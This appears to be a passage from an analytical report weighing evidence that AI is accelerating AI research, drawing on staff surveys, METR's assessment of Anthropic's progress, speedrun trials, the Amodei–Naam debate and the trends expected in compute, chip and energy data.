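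Surveys come a little closer to measuring output, but their results vary widely. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In METR's own survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x.

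Large individual gains are compatible with a modest change in the company's overall pace. If AI made 45% of a research process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go

1 / (0.55 + 0.45 / 12) = 1.7

times as fast. Staff might answer for the tasks on which they use AI, and not for the hours they spend waiting for experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far, because Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for eleven weeks from August 2026.

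METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

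| Estimate | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | Their own productivity | 12x |
| Anthropic staff survey, Claude Mythos Preview | Their own productivity | 4x |
| METR survey, early 2026 | Technical workers' own productivity | 1.4x–2x |
| METR, Anthropic's models | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9x |
| METR, all developers' models | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.4x |

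METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the rise in late 2025. If growth rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7

That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". However, Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review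 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

The estimates in Anthropic's newer system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, are also rising. thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5x from the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7x from the Haiku 5.5 card. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included unreleased models, so the sequence doesn't show that the pace rose from one card to the next.

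There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself acknowledges that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The 80% is a judgement based on interviews and internal data, and no experiment supports it.

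### Independent trials

Experiments outside the laboratories have found smaller effects. METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

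Each AI model started from an advanced version of the code and could spend up to $10,000. At the human rate, that would buy a gain of about 4%. The AI models made only small contributions. This fits the apple-picking model, since contestants had already found the easy gains.

In an earlier METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced software developers less productive. Both trials may be out of date, because the laboratories' use of agents rose most steeply afterwards. The speedrun also measured what AI could do alone, while Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the current benefit comes from AI working as an assistant. A fair test of the laboratories' claims would be to give some research teams the newest models and others an older one, then compare their results several months later.

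### Amodei and Naam

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry. He called on developers to slow down. Naam, writing the same month, saw no sign that AI progress had kept accelerating after it sped up in 2024.

Naam relies partly on OpenAI's internal data, in which the company's models completed without help only 86% of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If each attempt were independent, the chance of completing ten such tasks in a row would be 0.86^10, or 22%. Naam estimates that the models' 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes for this research work, whereas their benchmark scores implied about four hours. The benchmarks use different tasks, but a 16-fold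 gap is a strong reason not to infer research ability from benchmarks alone.

These figures are good evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme by itself, but weaker evidence against Amodei's claim, because an assistant that often needs correcting can still save a researcher time. The two men are also partly discussing different thresholds. Naam mainly asks whether AI can drive its own progress without further outside help, and a feedback loop too weak for that could still double the pace.

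Naam and Amodei do disagree about whether progress has recently sped up. Public data support Naam, since GPT-6 Astra's ECI score was close to what the existing trend predicted. But that trend line includes models up to June 2026, so it may already reflect part of any acceleration. METR's data include three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, mostly too late for Naam to have seen any results. The data on these models support Amodei, but they come from his company and outsiders can't check them.

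Amodei has reasons both to overstate and to understate the effect. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might attract investors but also bring tighter regulation. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. The finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research is therefore more credible than Amodei's claim about the industry. The closest evidence for that claim is the 1.4x estimate.

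### How this driver would appear in the data

AI's help with research would change the trends in a different order than an increase in chips would. Extra chips should raise training compute before capability improves. With AI's help, laboratories should first use more AI in their own work, and then methods and capability should improve faster while training compute stays on its earlier trend. Growth in computing power and energy use would speed up only later, once better products had brought in more money and companies had built more data centres.

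| Series | Expected change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in laboratories | Rises first | Steep rise in 2026, self-reported |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Gains speed up | No reliable estimates for 2026 |
| Capability | Growth speeds up next | About 1.9x at Anthropic, less clear elsewhere |
| Training compute | No early change | No sign of acceleration |
| Chip sales | Growth speeds up later | No clear rise |
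| Electricity use | Growth speeds up last | Annual data end in 2025 |
| Published papers | Unclear, since laboratories publish little | Recent surge, partly AI-written text |

The early part of this pattern may be visible at one company, but the later part is not, so there is no good evidence that AI's help with research has become a shared driver of computing, energy and research output. Data-centre electricity use grew faster in 2025, but AI's help with research can't explain that, because most of the rise in AI use at the laboratories came later.

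A later effect would most plausibly appear in capital spending. Four of the largest technology companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a trend of about 70% a year for a slightly larger group. The difference is small, and growing demand from ordinary customers could explain it just as well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests watching the price of computing, which should rise if better methods make each chip more valuable faster than factories can add chips. Rental prices rose in early 2026, but a chip shortage would raise them whatever was causing the demand.

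Research agents use too little computing to affect the totals directly. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who each spent $600 on agents every day of the year, they would spend about $440 million, under 1% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026. Any noticeable effect on chips and electricity would have to come through investment and customers, with a delay of perhaps two years for large new sites.

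AI's help with research could slow growth in computing power and energy use for a time. If it led to methods that needed half as much computation, a developer could reach the same capability with fewer chips. Developers have usually used such savings to train larger models, but they might not if money were short.

Comparing kinds of research would be a better test than waiting for the totals to change. If AI is responsible for the recent acceleration, gains should have sped up most in work that a computer can easily check, such as making training code run faster, and least in the design of new architectures. A general cause, such as more staff, should speed up both. Anthropic has this information but withheld the details of what is driving its speed-up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish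 promised a separate company report on the pace of its progress.
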